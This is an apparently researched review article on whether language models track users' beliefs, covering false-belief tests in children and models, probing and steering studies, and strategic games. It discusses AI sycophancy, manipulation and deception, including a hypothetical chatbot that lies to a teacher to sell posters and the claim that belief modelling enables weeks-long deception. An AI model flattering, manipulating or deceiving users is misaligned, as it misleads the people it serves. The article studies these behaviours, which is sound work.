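# Do language models model their users' beliefs, and does that let them manipulate people?

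## What it means for a language model to model a user's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others, and to predict or influence them on that basis. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. In the past few years, researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but they disagree about what the results show. A user model is the information about a user that a language model holds internally and that shapes its replies. If this includes the user's beliefs, some of which may be mistaken, it could help the language model explain things to the user or mislead them.

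Suppose a teacher planning a lesson with a chatbot writes that she will open with the Great Wall of China, "since astronauts can see it from space". This common belief is mostly wrong. According to NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005), the wall generally isn't visible to the unaided eye even from low Earth orbit, because its material has about the same colour and texture as the land around it. The chatbot doesn't correct her, and they go on to discuss a class trip. Twenty messages later, she asks which human-made things astronauts can see with the naked eye. The chatbot answers, "Besides the Great Wall, they can see cities at night, major roads and airports."

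At least three different processes could produce that sentence.

One is echoing, in which the model repeats the teacher's earlier words without representing anyone's belief. Those words are still part of the text the model processes when it writes, and a question about astronauts and eyesight makes "Great Wall" a likely phrase to recur. The model might produce the same phrase even if the teacher had written that her pupils believe the myth and she does not.

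Another possible explanation is association. People who write about the wall in this way usually hold the popular misconception, and the model may produce what suits that type of person. Models pick up a good deal about authors from their prose. In *Language Models Model Us*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles. It got the author's gender right 86 percent of the time and college education 79 percent, compared with 50 and 56 percent for a baseline that used only the make-up of the population. Its probabilities for age and sexual orientation scored no better than the baseline's. But this is knowledge about a kind of person. If the teacher held an odd variant of the myth, such as that astronauts can see only the western half of the wall, a model relying on association would still produce the standard version.

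The remaining possibility is that the model keeps a separate record of this teacher's belief. It would then represent both that the wall is not visible and that she thinks it is, and would use her belief in composing the reply. The model could equally use the same record to correct her ("the wall you mentioned earlier isn't on the list"), so even if the record exists, that doesn't settle what the model does with it.

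The way developers build chat models makes all of this plausible. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Copying from earlier in a text and guessing who wrote it both help with prediction. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions. Human raters also label its outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developers want, and further training makes the preferred kind of output more frequent. Responses that affirm the user tend to get higher ratings, according to earlier research reviewed in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). This training neither requires the model to keep a record of the user's beliefs nor prevents it from doing so. Keller and Eisenmann warn against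 inferring simple processing from a simple objective, because survival and reproduction are also simple objectives and they gave rise to animals that defend territory and form social bonds.

### The false-belief task

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity when they asked whether chimpanzees understand minds. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) retells an argument that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made in 1978. If you know there is chocolate in the basket and you watch someone search for food, you can predict that they will go to the basket without considering what they believe. When a belief is true, tracking the belief and reporting the facts give the same answer. If the teacher had believed, correctly, that astronauts can see cities at night, a chatbot that tracked her belief and one that recited facts would both have listed cities. A test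 has to use a false belief to tell the two apart.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test in 1983. Their abstract, which appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, describes children watching a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the children must point to where the character will look when he returns. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds chose the original location in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57 percent of those aged 4 to 6 and 86 percent of those aged 6 to 9. In a continuation of the stories, the character wants either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to inform a friend. When children had the character's belief right, 85 percent of the time they also worked out that he would send the friend to the old location and the rival to the new one, not knowing that the object is there.

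The standard version of the false-belief test comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story. Every child in the study answered both of these control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 preschool children without a diagnosis and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome were right on both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children were wrong on both. Those 16 always pointed to where the marble actually was, even when it was in a new location, the experimenter's pocket, on the second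 trial. This rules out random pointing and a habit of choosing one container.

In the unexpected-contents task, a child sees a familiar candy tube, says what is in it, and then finds a pencil inside. The experimenter asks what the child had thought was there or, in another version, what someone who hasn't looked would think. Written adaptations of this task became a common test for language models. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) discusses one in which Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave a 100 percent probability that Sam would see popcorn when she opened the bag, and a 99 percent probability that she had believed it contained chocolate before she opened it.

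That is the right pattern, and it rules out a model that only reports facts, but other shortcuts could also produce it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" correctly predicts where Sally will look without attributing any belief to her. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe a shortcut closer to association in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. In their example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, Sally moves it to the bedroom, and a model predicts that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. Psychologists also dispute how much the task measures in children, especially since versions for infants replaced the spoken answer with looking time.

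### Four marks of belief modelling

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over language models to people confusing the claim that a model gives the same answers as humans with the claim that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot passes the mirror test, a classic test of self-recognition, without recognising itself. Matching human answers on a familiar test is therefore not enough evidence of real belief modelling. Four signs would together make shortcuts an unlikely explanation.

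A model that tracks beliefs keeps what someone believes separate from what is true. Suppose a teacher believes the Great Wall of China is visible from orbit. The model should be able to report that she believes this, and still answer no when asked neutrally whether the wall is visible. A model that can only recite facts would fail this test, as would one that has accepted her claim as fact. Current models can fail too. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) documents that when users state a belief based on an incorrect claim, models often fact-check the claim and fail to acknowledge that the user believes it.

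Belief modelling also survives rewording. Researchers test this with perturbations, small changes to a test item that should either alter the answer or leave it alone if the test-taker really tracks beliefs. Changing the teacher's "from space" to "from the space station" should make no difference, but having her attribute the claim to her pupils instead of herself should matter a great deal. Perturbations are meant to expose memorised test items and surface heuristics, which are shortcuts that get the right answer from wording or typical patterns without representing anyone's belief. Ullman found that GPT-3.5 failed after changes as small as making Sam's bag transparent. He argues that if a machine answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should conclude that it probably never learned to multiply, not give it a score of 99 percent. Hu and colleagues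 object that failures also need careful interpretation, since a model might miss the transparent bag because it doesn't connect transparency with seeing, which is a gap in its knowledge of physics.

A further mark of modelling a user's beliefs is that the behaviour depends on an internal state, so altering that state changes the behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. Keller and Eisenmann cite one that told true statements from false with 94 percent accuracy, using a single layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. A probe alone is not enough, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. Steering helps to rule out this possibility by changing the internal activity along a chosen direction, often one that a probe has found, to see whether behaviour changes. *Language Models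 Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gives an example with a story character, a potter named Fatima who hasn't noticed that her kiln switched itself on overnight. The unaltered model answered that she believes the kiln is hot, but after the intervention it answered that she believes it is off and cool. With users, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal estimate of the user's intent changed its refusals while the request stayed the same. In the teacher's case, altering the record of her belief would ideally remove "besides the Great Wall" from the reply without changing the model's answer to the neutral question. The rest of the model's behaviour also has to hold steady, because crude damage to the network could change the reply as well.

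Finally, the model has to use the information when it acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes predicting another agent's mental states from "functional" theory of mind, which means adapting one's own behaviour to those predictions. A model that answers quiz questions about minds but ignores the answers when it acts doesn't meet this condition. Children can adapt their behaviour in this way well before they are old enough to pass the standard task. In an experiment Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds asked a parent for help getting a toy down from a shelf. They named the toy and pointed to it more often if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Moore and colleagues set a more demanding standard, planning theory of mind, which means using a causal picture of someone's beliefs and desires to work out how to change them. They contrast it with associative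 theory of mind, a learned mapping from cues about mental states to likely behaviour, which can be used to predict where Sally will search without understanding why she searches there.

### Sycophancy, persuasion, manipulation and deception

A language model might use its model of a user to persuade, manipulate or deceive them, and these terms overlap in ordinary speech. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Rational persuasion is persuasion that works through evidence and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them.

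The term "sycophancy" comes from a different literature. Shapira and colleagues use "factual sycophancy" to mean endorsing a user's false claim that the model would otherwise reject. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) studies social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's conduct, feelings or framing more than is warranted.

| Term | Meaning | With the teacher |
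| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational persuasion | Influence through evidence and reasons | The chatbot tells her that the Chinese astronaut Yang Liwei could not see the wall, and explains why |
| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or impairs reasoning | It tells her that colleagues will laugh at her unless she drops the claim |
| Deception | Deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief | Set up to sell posters of the wall, it assures her that astronauts see it easily |
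| Factual sycophancy | Endorsing a false claim that the model would otherwise reject | It lists the wall for her, but leaves it out when someone else asks neutrally |
| Social sycophancy | Unwarranted affirmation of conduct, feelings or framing | It calls a weak lesson plan superb |

The manipulation in the table pushes her towards the truth, but it still counts as manipulation because Akbulut and colleagues define the term by how the influence works, regardless of what belief results.

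Sycophancy has no fixed place among these nested categories. A sycophantic reply accommodates the user too much, but it need not aim to change anything. If the model wrote "besides the Great Wall" because it was echoing the teacher, her false belief becomes firmer but nobody has deceived her. The same words would be deception if the model held a record of her mistake and chose them to preserve it, so the wording alone can't show whether the reply is deceptive.

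### The two disputed questions

Researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs to others. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75 percent of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-olds, and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites work by Trott and colleagues on 41 open-weight models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters know. Ullman, the best-known sceptic, reported failures in GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, but he meant his argument to apply to later models too. He holds that a machine could pass every variation of the tasks and still lack theory of mind, since we may judge it by the process behind its answers as well as by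 the answers.

Others reject a yes-or-no answer. Keller and Eisenmann treat cognitive capacities as matters of degree. Moore and colleagues credit o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with associative theory of mind but find no evidence of planning theory of mind. But *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5 completed around 80 percent of tasks that required planning actions to give other agents particular beliefs, more than the human participants did.

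The other dispute is whether any such capacity drives sycophancy and manipulation. Cheng and colleagues think social sycophancy is explained by models' assumptions about the user, in particular that people want validation, and steering those assumptions changes how sycophantic the replies are. Shapira and colleagues think the user matters much less in factual sycophancy, which they see as a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model revises an answer using information in the conversation. In their experiments, models also adopted false claims from other sources, and did so more readily when the source looked reliable. Myra Cheng is an author of both papers, and the two accounts can both be right because they explain different behaviour.

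Positions differ more on persuasion and deception. *Language Models Model Us* argues for a strong link between modeling people's beliefs and deceiving them, using the example of a con artist. A con artist has to stay believable for weeks and can lose a victim's trust with one implausible claim, so they need a detailed picture of what the victim believes. Moore and colleagues found that o3 did no better than chance at persuading a strictly rational bot whose knowledge and preferences it had to discover, yet it outperformed human persuaders when the targets were people. They conclude that persuasion can be effective without planning theory of mind. Their result covers persuasion within a single conversation, so it doesn't settle whether deceiving someone over weeks requires a detailed model of their beliefs.

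## What the replication dispute over children's false-belief tests shows

Researchers borrowed the false-belief task from developmental psychology, where the name covers two quite different bodies of evidence. In one, an experimenter asks a child aloud where Sally will look, and the results have held up for decades. In the other, which grew quickly after 2005, the experimenter records where an infant looks without asking a question, and many of the results have not held up.

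### The spoken question

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of the spoken task, with 591 test conditions. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80 percent of the time. They reached 50 percent correct at about 44 months and were reliably above chance from 48 months. Nearly all the tests offered two answers, so a child who was guessing would have been right half the time. Children younger than about three and a half did significantly worse than that. They consistently said, wrongly, that the character would look where the object really was.

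Most details of the test hardly matter. Children did equally well whether the experimenter asked where the character would look or what he would think, whether the character was a doll or a real person, and whether an object had changed place or a box had unexpected contents. They were no better at reporting their own earlier false belief than at attributing one to somebody else. A few changes did help. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled if the object no longer existed when the child was asked, for instance because someone had used up the chocolate, and nearly doubled if someone had moved it to trick the character. But these changes helped about equally at every age.

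Wellman and colleagues count this against the idea that three-year-olds already understand false beliefs and fail only because the test is awkward. If that were true, an easier test should help the youngest children most and lift them above chance. Still, general mental skills play some part. In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes combined 102 studies of almost 10,000 children and found a moderate association between false-belief performance and executive function, which includes controlling impulses and keeping information in mind. The correlation fits two explanations. A child with poor self-control might know what Sally thinks and point to where the marble really is anyway, or self-control might help children acquire the idea of belief in the first place.

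### The case for infants

Infants can't answer questions, but they tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used this tendency to test 15-month-olds, who watched a woman search for an object that had moved without her knowledge. The infants looked longer when she searched where it really was than when she searched where she had last seen it, as if they expected her to act on her outdated belief. In *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, Leslie (2005) wrote that this finding, if correct, dramatically supports the view that the ability to understand others' beliefs starts very early.

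Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tested whether two-year-olds would predict an action before it happened. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, describe the design. In a film, a puppet puts a ball into one of two boxes while a woman watches from behind a panel with a window above each box. The windows light up, a sound plays, and she reaches through the window above the ball. After two of these familiarisation trials comes one of two tests:

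- The woman sees the puppet move the ball from the left box to the right one. She turns away, and the puppet takes the ball out of the scene. She should now reach to the right.
- The woman turns away while the ball is still in the left box, and misses both the move to the right and the removal. She should reach to the left.

The ball is gone in both tests, so its real location can't attract the child's eyes. Comparing the tests also shows whether children are just looking at the last box that held the ball, because children who always did so would pass the first test and fail the second. The researchers analysed results from 20 children, ten per test, and most looked to the correct window.

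The early-competence view was persuasive because different methods seemed to agree. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) describe experiments in which infants pointed to an object that had ended up in an adult's way while she was away. The infants pointed less if she had seen it reappear, or if she had no reason to avoid it. Apes, too, appeared to anticipate where a mistaken agent would go. *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction* (Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues) recounts a 1994 experiment in which children just under three looked at the correct location while giving the wrong spoken answer. On the early-competence view, the spoken task underestimates young children because they have to interpret an odd question and suppress the urge to point at the real object.

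### The rule that gives the same answer

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman answered Onishi and Baillargeon in 2005 with a simpler explanation. Infants may have no notion of belief and simply follow the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. This rule also works for Sally, and it predicts the right window in both of Southgate's tests, so even a perfect replication of her result would not rule out this explanation. Cecilia Heyes later proposed an even more basic one, that an infant might look longer at a scene simply because it is perceptually new, whatever the woman in it believes.

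Perner and Ruffman also argued that psychologists are justified in crediting four-year-olds with understanding false belief only because these children show it in a variety of situations. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) took this up as a challenge and reported that 18-month-olds could also attribute a false belief about an object's identity. This was a good test because a rule about where people last saw an object doesn't obviously predict what they will do when they are mistaken about what the object is. But someone can always propose another rule to fit the new case, and the question is then whether one ability explains the results more simply than a growing list of rules.

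Some psychologists think that infants and four-year-olds have different abilities. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that toddlers first acquire a practical understanding, which lets them respond sensibly to a misinformed person they are dealing with, and that they can't step back and judge what that person believes until preschool age. This would explain why children might act correctly before they answer correctly, but it assumes that the early findings are real.

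### What happened when researchers repeated the tests

Kampis and colleagues, who include Southgate and Csibra, showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, with one change to a sound effect. They excluded 70 children for inattention, procedural errors or failing to look at either side during the test. Of the remaining 90, only 49 (54 percent) looked to the correct side on the second familiarisation trial, when the woman knew where the ball was. Of those 49, 22 (45 percent) looked to the correct side in the false-belief test. Both figures are close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

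The first of these failures is more important. If children don't predict that a woman will reach for a ball she has just seen, where they look can't reveal what they think she believes. Kampis and colleagues therefore say that their null result neither supports nor undermines theory of mind in infants. The original 2007 study may also have selected some children who just happened to look the right way. In that study, 20 of 31 children passed the familiarisation stage, but if all 31 had looked at random, 20 or more would have passed about 7 percent of the time.

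Tobias Schuwerk and three co-authors had failed to replicate the effect in 2018, and many of their participants also didn't anticipate the action during familiarisation. The same year, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy surveyed 65 published and unpublished studies. Failed and partial replications outnumbered full ones, whichever method the studies used, according to Zimmer's (2025) summary in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. The survey counted replications but didn't estimate the size of the effect, so it can't rule out a small one.

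A 2019 meta-analysis by Pamela Barone and colleagues found that the positive results came mainly from early studies with small samples. Wellman and colleagues had checked the spoken task for the same warning sign and found that early and late studies gave nearly identical results. This contrast is probably the best reason to trust the spoken-task results more.

Kaltefleiter and colleagues tried to avoid the weakness of single-trial tests. They followed 185 children, testing as many as they could at 27, 36 and 52 months, and gave them up to twelve false-belief trials at each age. Each trial showed a film in which a mouse runs through a forked tunnel into one of two boxes while another animal looks for it. The mouse then moves to the second box and leaves the scene. As in Southgate's experiment, the pursuer sees the move between boxes in half the trials.

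This time the familiarisation trials worked. Children scored about 70 percent at every age, so they understood that the animal wanted to find the mouse. In the false-belief trials they scored above chance (55 to 60 percent) when the pursuer had seen the move, but below chance (42 to 45 percent) when it had not.

| What might guide the child's look | Pursuer saw the move | Pursuer missed the move |
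| --- | --- | --- |
| The pursuer's belief | Second box | First box |
| "People look where they last saw the thing" | Second box | First box |
| The last box the mouse was in | Second box | Second box |
| Guessing | Either box | Either box |
| What the children did | Second box, 55 to 60 percent | Second box, 55 to 58 percent |

The children mostly looked at the last box where they themselves had seen the mouse. This counts equally against belief tracking and Perner and Ruffman's rule, since both require the child to notice what the pursuer missed. However, at 52 months, children who did better in the trials where the pursuer saw the move also did somewhat better on spoken false-belief tasks, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply looking where they last saw the mouse. The correlation was modest (0.29, in 57 children), and Kaltefleiter and colleagues conclude that they can't exclude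 the simpler strategy.

### ManyBabies 2 and what a test of ignorance can show

The largest attempt to settle the dispute is ManyBabies 2, a consortium of researchers who reported the original findings and researchers who failed to reproduce them. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. The consortium tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults with a new film in which a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel. The film solved the familiarisation problem. Just before the test, both toddlers and adults looked more often than chance at the exit where the bear was about to appear.

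The test compared knowledge with ignorance, not with false belief. In the knowledge condition, the bear watches the mouse leave one box and hide in the other. In the ignorance condition, the bear is away and sees neither hiding place. Someone who keeps track of what the bear has seen should look towards the mouse's exit more in the knowledge condition. Adults did this. In the statistical model Zimmer reproduces with the full manuscript, they spent about 58 percent of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear knew, and 38 percent when it didn't. For toddlers the figures were about 56 and 66 percent, the reverse of the prediction. The direction of their first look gave only weak evidence of any difference.

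If the toddlers had passed, they would have shown that they register who has seen what. Attributing false beliefs requires this but also requires more, because an ignorant bear has no particular belief about where the mouse is. It should therefore be equally likely to try either exit. The adults looked more towards the wrong one, so they may have been using a rough rule that ignorant agents make mistakes. Knudsen and Liszkowski discuss the same doubt about infants who point to warn an adult, since the infants might understand only that she lacks information, without representing what she wrongly thinks. Similarly, a chatbot could treat the teacher who believes that astronauts can see the Great Wall as uninformed about space, and explain the basics without ever representing her specific false belief.

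The toddlers' result doesn't show that they can't track knowledge either. The consortium had said in advance that a negative result would be ambiguous, because it had designed the film to match later false-belief trials rather than to be as simple as possible. One explanation is that toddlers may have missed what the bear saw. During the mouse's move, they mostly followed the mouse, while adults glanced back and forth between mouse and bear, especially when the bear was watching. A more generous explanation is that toddlers watched the mouse's side because they expected the mouse to give the ignorant bear a hint so that the game could continue. If so, the same look means different things in a toddler and in an adult. Both explanations came after the data and still need testing.

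Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, calls the existing evidence for early belief understanding fragile at best, but thinks the usual tests, in which a stranger looks for an object, are too dull to give toddlers much reason to care what anyone believes. Beliefs matter more when someone throws away a bag with another person's lunch inside, because this is cruel if they knew about the lunch but an honest mistake if they thought the bag was empty.

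### Lessons for testing any mind

A false-belief item needs a control that is as similar as possible except that nobody is mistaken. Kampis and colleagues could tell that their test had failed only because the familiarisation trials served as this control. The equivalent for a language model is to ask where Sally will look when she has watched the marble move. If the model gets this wrong, its answer to the false-belief version is hard to interpret, whether right or wrong.

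The tester should also work out beforehand which other rules predict the same answer, include items where the rules predict different answers, and report scores on those items separately. The children Kaltefleiter tested had a fairly consistent habit, which shows in their separate scores on the two kinds of false-belief trial. Their average over both kinds was 50 or 51 percent, which looks like guessing. A language model that scores near chance overall could likewise be following a rule that works on half the items and fails on the rest.

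Failing a false-belief test is hard to interpret when the task requires more than understanding false beliefs. In a 2016 study that Kampis and colleagues discuss, even adults didn't look to the correct location when the object stayed in the scene at its new place, although they did when it left the scene. Adults have the concept of a false belief, so their eye movements probably didn't reflect their predictions.

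Defenders of early competence say that the trials where the pursuer misses the move are harder because the child must remember more. If so, scores on these trials should rise between two and four, when memory improves a great deal, but they didn't reliably rise. This weakens the defence, though it could survive if the trials are too demanding even for four-year-olds. Similarly, anyone who attributes a language model's error on a belief question to a lapse in some other skill should show that the model succeeds when the test doesn't need that skill.

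### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

A large language model, unlike an infant, has very probably been trained on the literature on false-belief tests. Sally's marble and the candy tube with a pencil in it appear in many textbooks, papers and web pages, usually with the correct answer and an explanation. A four-year-old who passes the standard story has worked something out, while a model may be completing a familiar text. Children's results are convincing because they come from a variety of tests, but that variety counts for less with a model, since most of the variations are in print and even altered items lose value once researchers publish them.

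The reasons a child might understand false beliefs but still fail the test don't apply neatly to language models either. Toddlers get bored, look away and struggle to put an answer into words. Language models don't have these problems, but they have others, which researchers have to identify by studying models rather than by borrowing a list from child psychology.

Running a model many times is also different from testing many children. The 521 toddlers in ManyBabies 2 have separate brains and histories, so a quirk in one child tends to average out. A thousand runs of the same model share one set of learned parameters, so any shortcut the model has learned will recur across runs. Repeating a test can therefore show that a model answers consistently without showing that it answers for the right reason.

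Comparing language models with children of a particular age requires particular caution. Kosinski compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds by their test scores. A six-year-old has spent years playing, arguing and hiding things from other people, and the child's score predicts a good deal about how the child will behave outside the laboratory. If the same look can mean different things in a toddler and an adult, there is even less reason to assume that a right answer means the same thing in a child and a language model.

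Models are much easier to study than children in one respect. A researcher can give a model the same story repeatedly, change one word, and start from an identical state each time, whereas taking a test once can affect how a child answers it again. The researcher can also use probes and steering as the model reads that Sally has left the room.

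## The case that language models track beliefs

Perner and Ruffman held that psychologists are justified in crediting four-year-olds with understanding false belief because the children show it in a variety of situations. People who think that language models track beliefs argue similarly. Models can predict what a character will do when that depends on a mistaken belief. They also succeed on tests that different researchers wrote for different purposes, and that have little in common except that the answer depends on someone's state of mind. On this view, a general ability to track beliefs explains all these successes better than a separate shortcut for each test.

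How convincing this is depends on how varied the tests really are, and on whether anyone has ruled out the better shortcuts.

### The results of 2023 and 2024

Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) gave eleven models 40 false-belief tasks. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task had eight scenarios. In one, a character holds a false belief, and in three closely matched controls the character's belief is true. The other four repeat these with details reversed, for example by swapping chocolate and popcorn in a story about a mislabelled bag.

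A model solved a task only if it got all eight scenarios right. Guessing between two answers would achieve that at most once in 256 tries. The controls also rule out some shortcuts. A model that always repeats the label on the bag would fail a control in which the character knows what is inside, and one that defaults to popcorn as the contents of a bag would fail when the contents are reversed. The oldest models solved no tasks, two models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20 percent, and GPT-4 solved 75 percent.

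Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) published a reply to Kosinski titled *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They credit him with ruling out simple heuristics but want researchers to test subtler alternatives, such as associative learning, as researchers who study animals and children have done.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests, irony, misdirection and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it, while LLaMA2 did better than people on that test.

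Follow-up tests by Strachan and colleagues suggested the opposite. They varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that LLaMA2 may have succeeded only because it was biased towards saying that people don't know things. GPT-4 seemed to make the right inference but avoid committing to it. So a score on one of these tests can overstate or understate a model's ability to track beliefs, and the number of tests passed is weak evidence unless each test has had this kind of follow-up.

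Memorised test items may also have inflated the early scores. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which Chen and colleagues avoided this by writing new questions. Models still scored above chance, and larger ones did better, so memorisation doesn't explain all of the success. But GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

The boldest claim of the period is that language models match adults at reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. The sentence "Ann thinks that Ben hopes that Cara knows", for example, nests three mental states. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions about nested mental states and gave them to five models and a new sample of adults. GPT-4 reached adult level overall and beat the adults on sixth-order questions. Street and colleagues conclude that the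 best models have "developed a generalised capacity for ToM". But adults may fail at six levels because they lose track of the sentence, while a model can consult the whole text at every step, an advantage that has little to do with understanding minds.

### What models pick up from text

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so none of these studies can show what the model learned from. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used 192 short passages modelled on the Sally story, with the first character either present or absent when the object moves. Each passage breaks off at "John looks for the book in the" or "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the old and new locations as the next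 word.

Only 14 of the 41 models reliably shifted towards the old location when the character had missed the move. The best model scored 74.5 percent and the average was 56.4 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people and 50 percent expected from guessing. Model size was the only property that clearly predicted accuracy, which rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models, which may well do better.

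They also asked how far language statistics alone can account for human answers. If people relied only on the word patterns that a model learns, knowing whether the character saw the move wouldn't help predict their answers once the model's probabilities were taken into account. But it helped a great deal, whichever of the 41 models supplied the probabilities. The best model's probabilities explained only about a quarter of the variation in human answers from passage to passage. People are evidently doing something that these models don't capture, even though the models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

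Language statistics could explain one effect. Both people and models chose the old location more often after "John thinks" than after "John looks for". Writers often use "thinks" for beliefs they doubt, so the word suggests that John is mistaken. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested saved copies of models from different points in their training on the same passages. The Pythia models, which were trained on at most about a tenth as much text as the Olmo2 models, stayed at chance at every size. The smallest Olmo2 model didn't improve much either, despite the additional text. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved much, and only late in pretraining, the stage in which a model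 learns to predict text.

This is roughly what we would expect if models track beliefs, since a hard ability should require both a large model and a lot of text. The order of learning also fits, since models generally learned to report plain facts, such as where the shovel was at the end of the story, before they could predict where a mistaken character would look.

But at the end of the main pretraining stage, the two larger Olmo2 models beat chance on false beliefs only when the passage used the word "thinks". When it used "looks for" instead, they did worse than chance. Late in its training, the 13-billion-parameter model also suddenly got worse at passages that used "thinks" when the character had seen the move. It seems to have learned that "thinks" signals a mistake and then applied this where nobody was mistaken. Later training on example answers and human preferences did improve its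 performance on false beliefs in passages without "thinks".

In what may be their most informative test, Rivière and colleagues asked where the character who had moved the object would look. That character always knows where the object is, but the 13-billion-parameter model's answer depended on whether the other character had seen the move. A system that kept a separate record of each person's beliefs shouldn't make this mistake. These models are small by current standards, so the result is better evidence about how the ability begins than about what the strongest models do.

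### Playing against someone who adapts

In all these tests, the model only answers questions about people. Strategic games test whether a model acts on what others believe, because a player's best move depends on what the opponent expects. The tasks in which GPT-5 planted beliefs in other agents also test this.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from four families in two such games. ("Mentalization" means theory of mind.) In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee's payoffs are as follows.

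| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee works | 50 points | 0 |
| Employee shirks | 0 | 50 points |

The game lasts 150 rounds. The employer is a program that learns how often the employee works and accounts for what its own past choices have led the employee to expect, so an employee who falls into a habit will do worse.

Suppose the employee has just shirked and earned 50 points because the employer didn't inspect. Beforehand, the employee thought the chance of no inspection was *p* = 0.5. The employee's next move depends on the strategy.

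- **Reinforcement learning** repeats whatever has paid off. Shirking paid, so the employee shirks again. This strategy doesn't represent the employer at all.
- **Fictitious play** tracks the employer's habits. It moves *p* part of the way towards what just happened, and if that part is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Working is worth 50 − 100*p* points more than shirking, which is −10, so the employee shirks again.
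- **Influence play** also considers what the employer has just learned. Say the employee thinks the employer had expected work with probability 0.2. Seeing the employee shirk will lower that expectation and make an inspection more likely. If this consideration has a weight of 0.6, *p* becomes 0.6 + 0.6 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.48. Working is now worth 2 points more than shirking, so the employee works.

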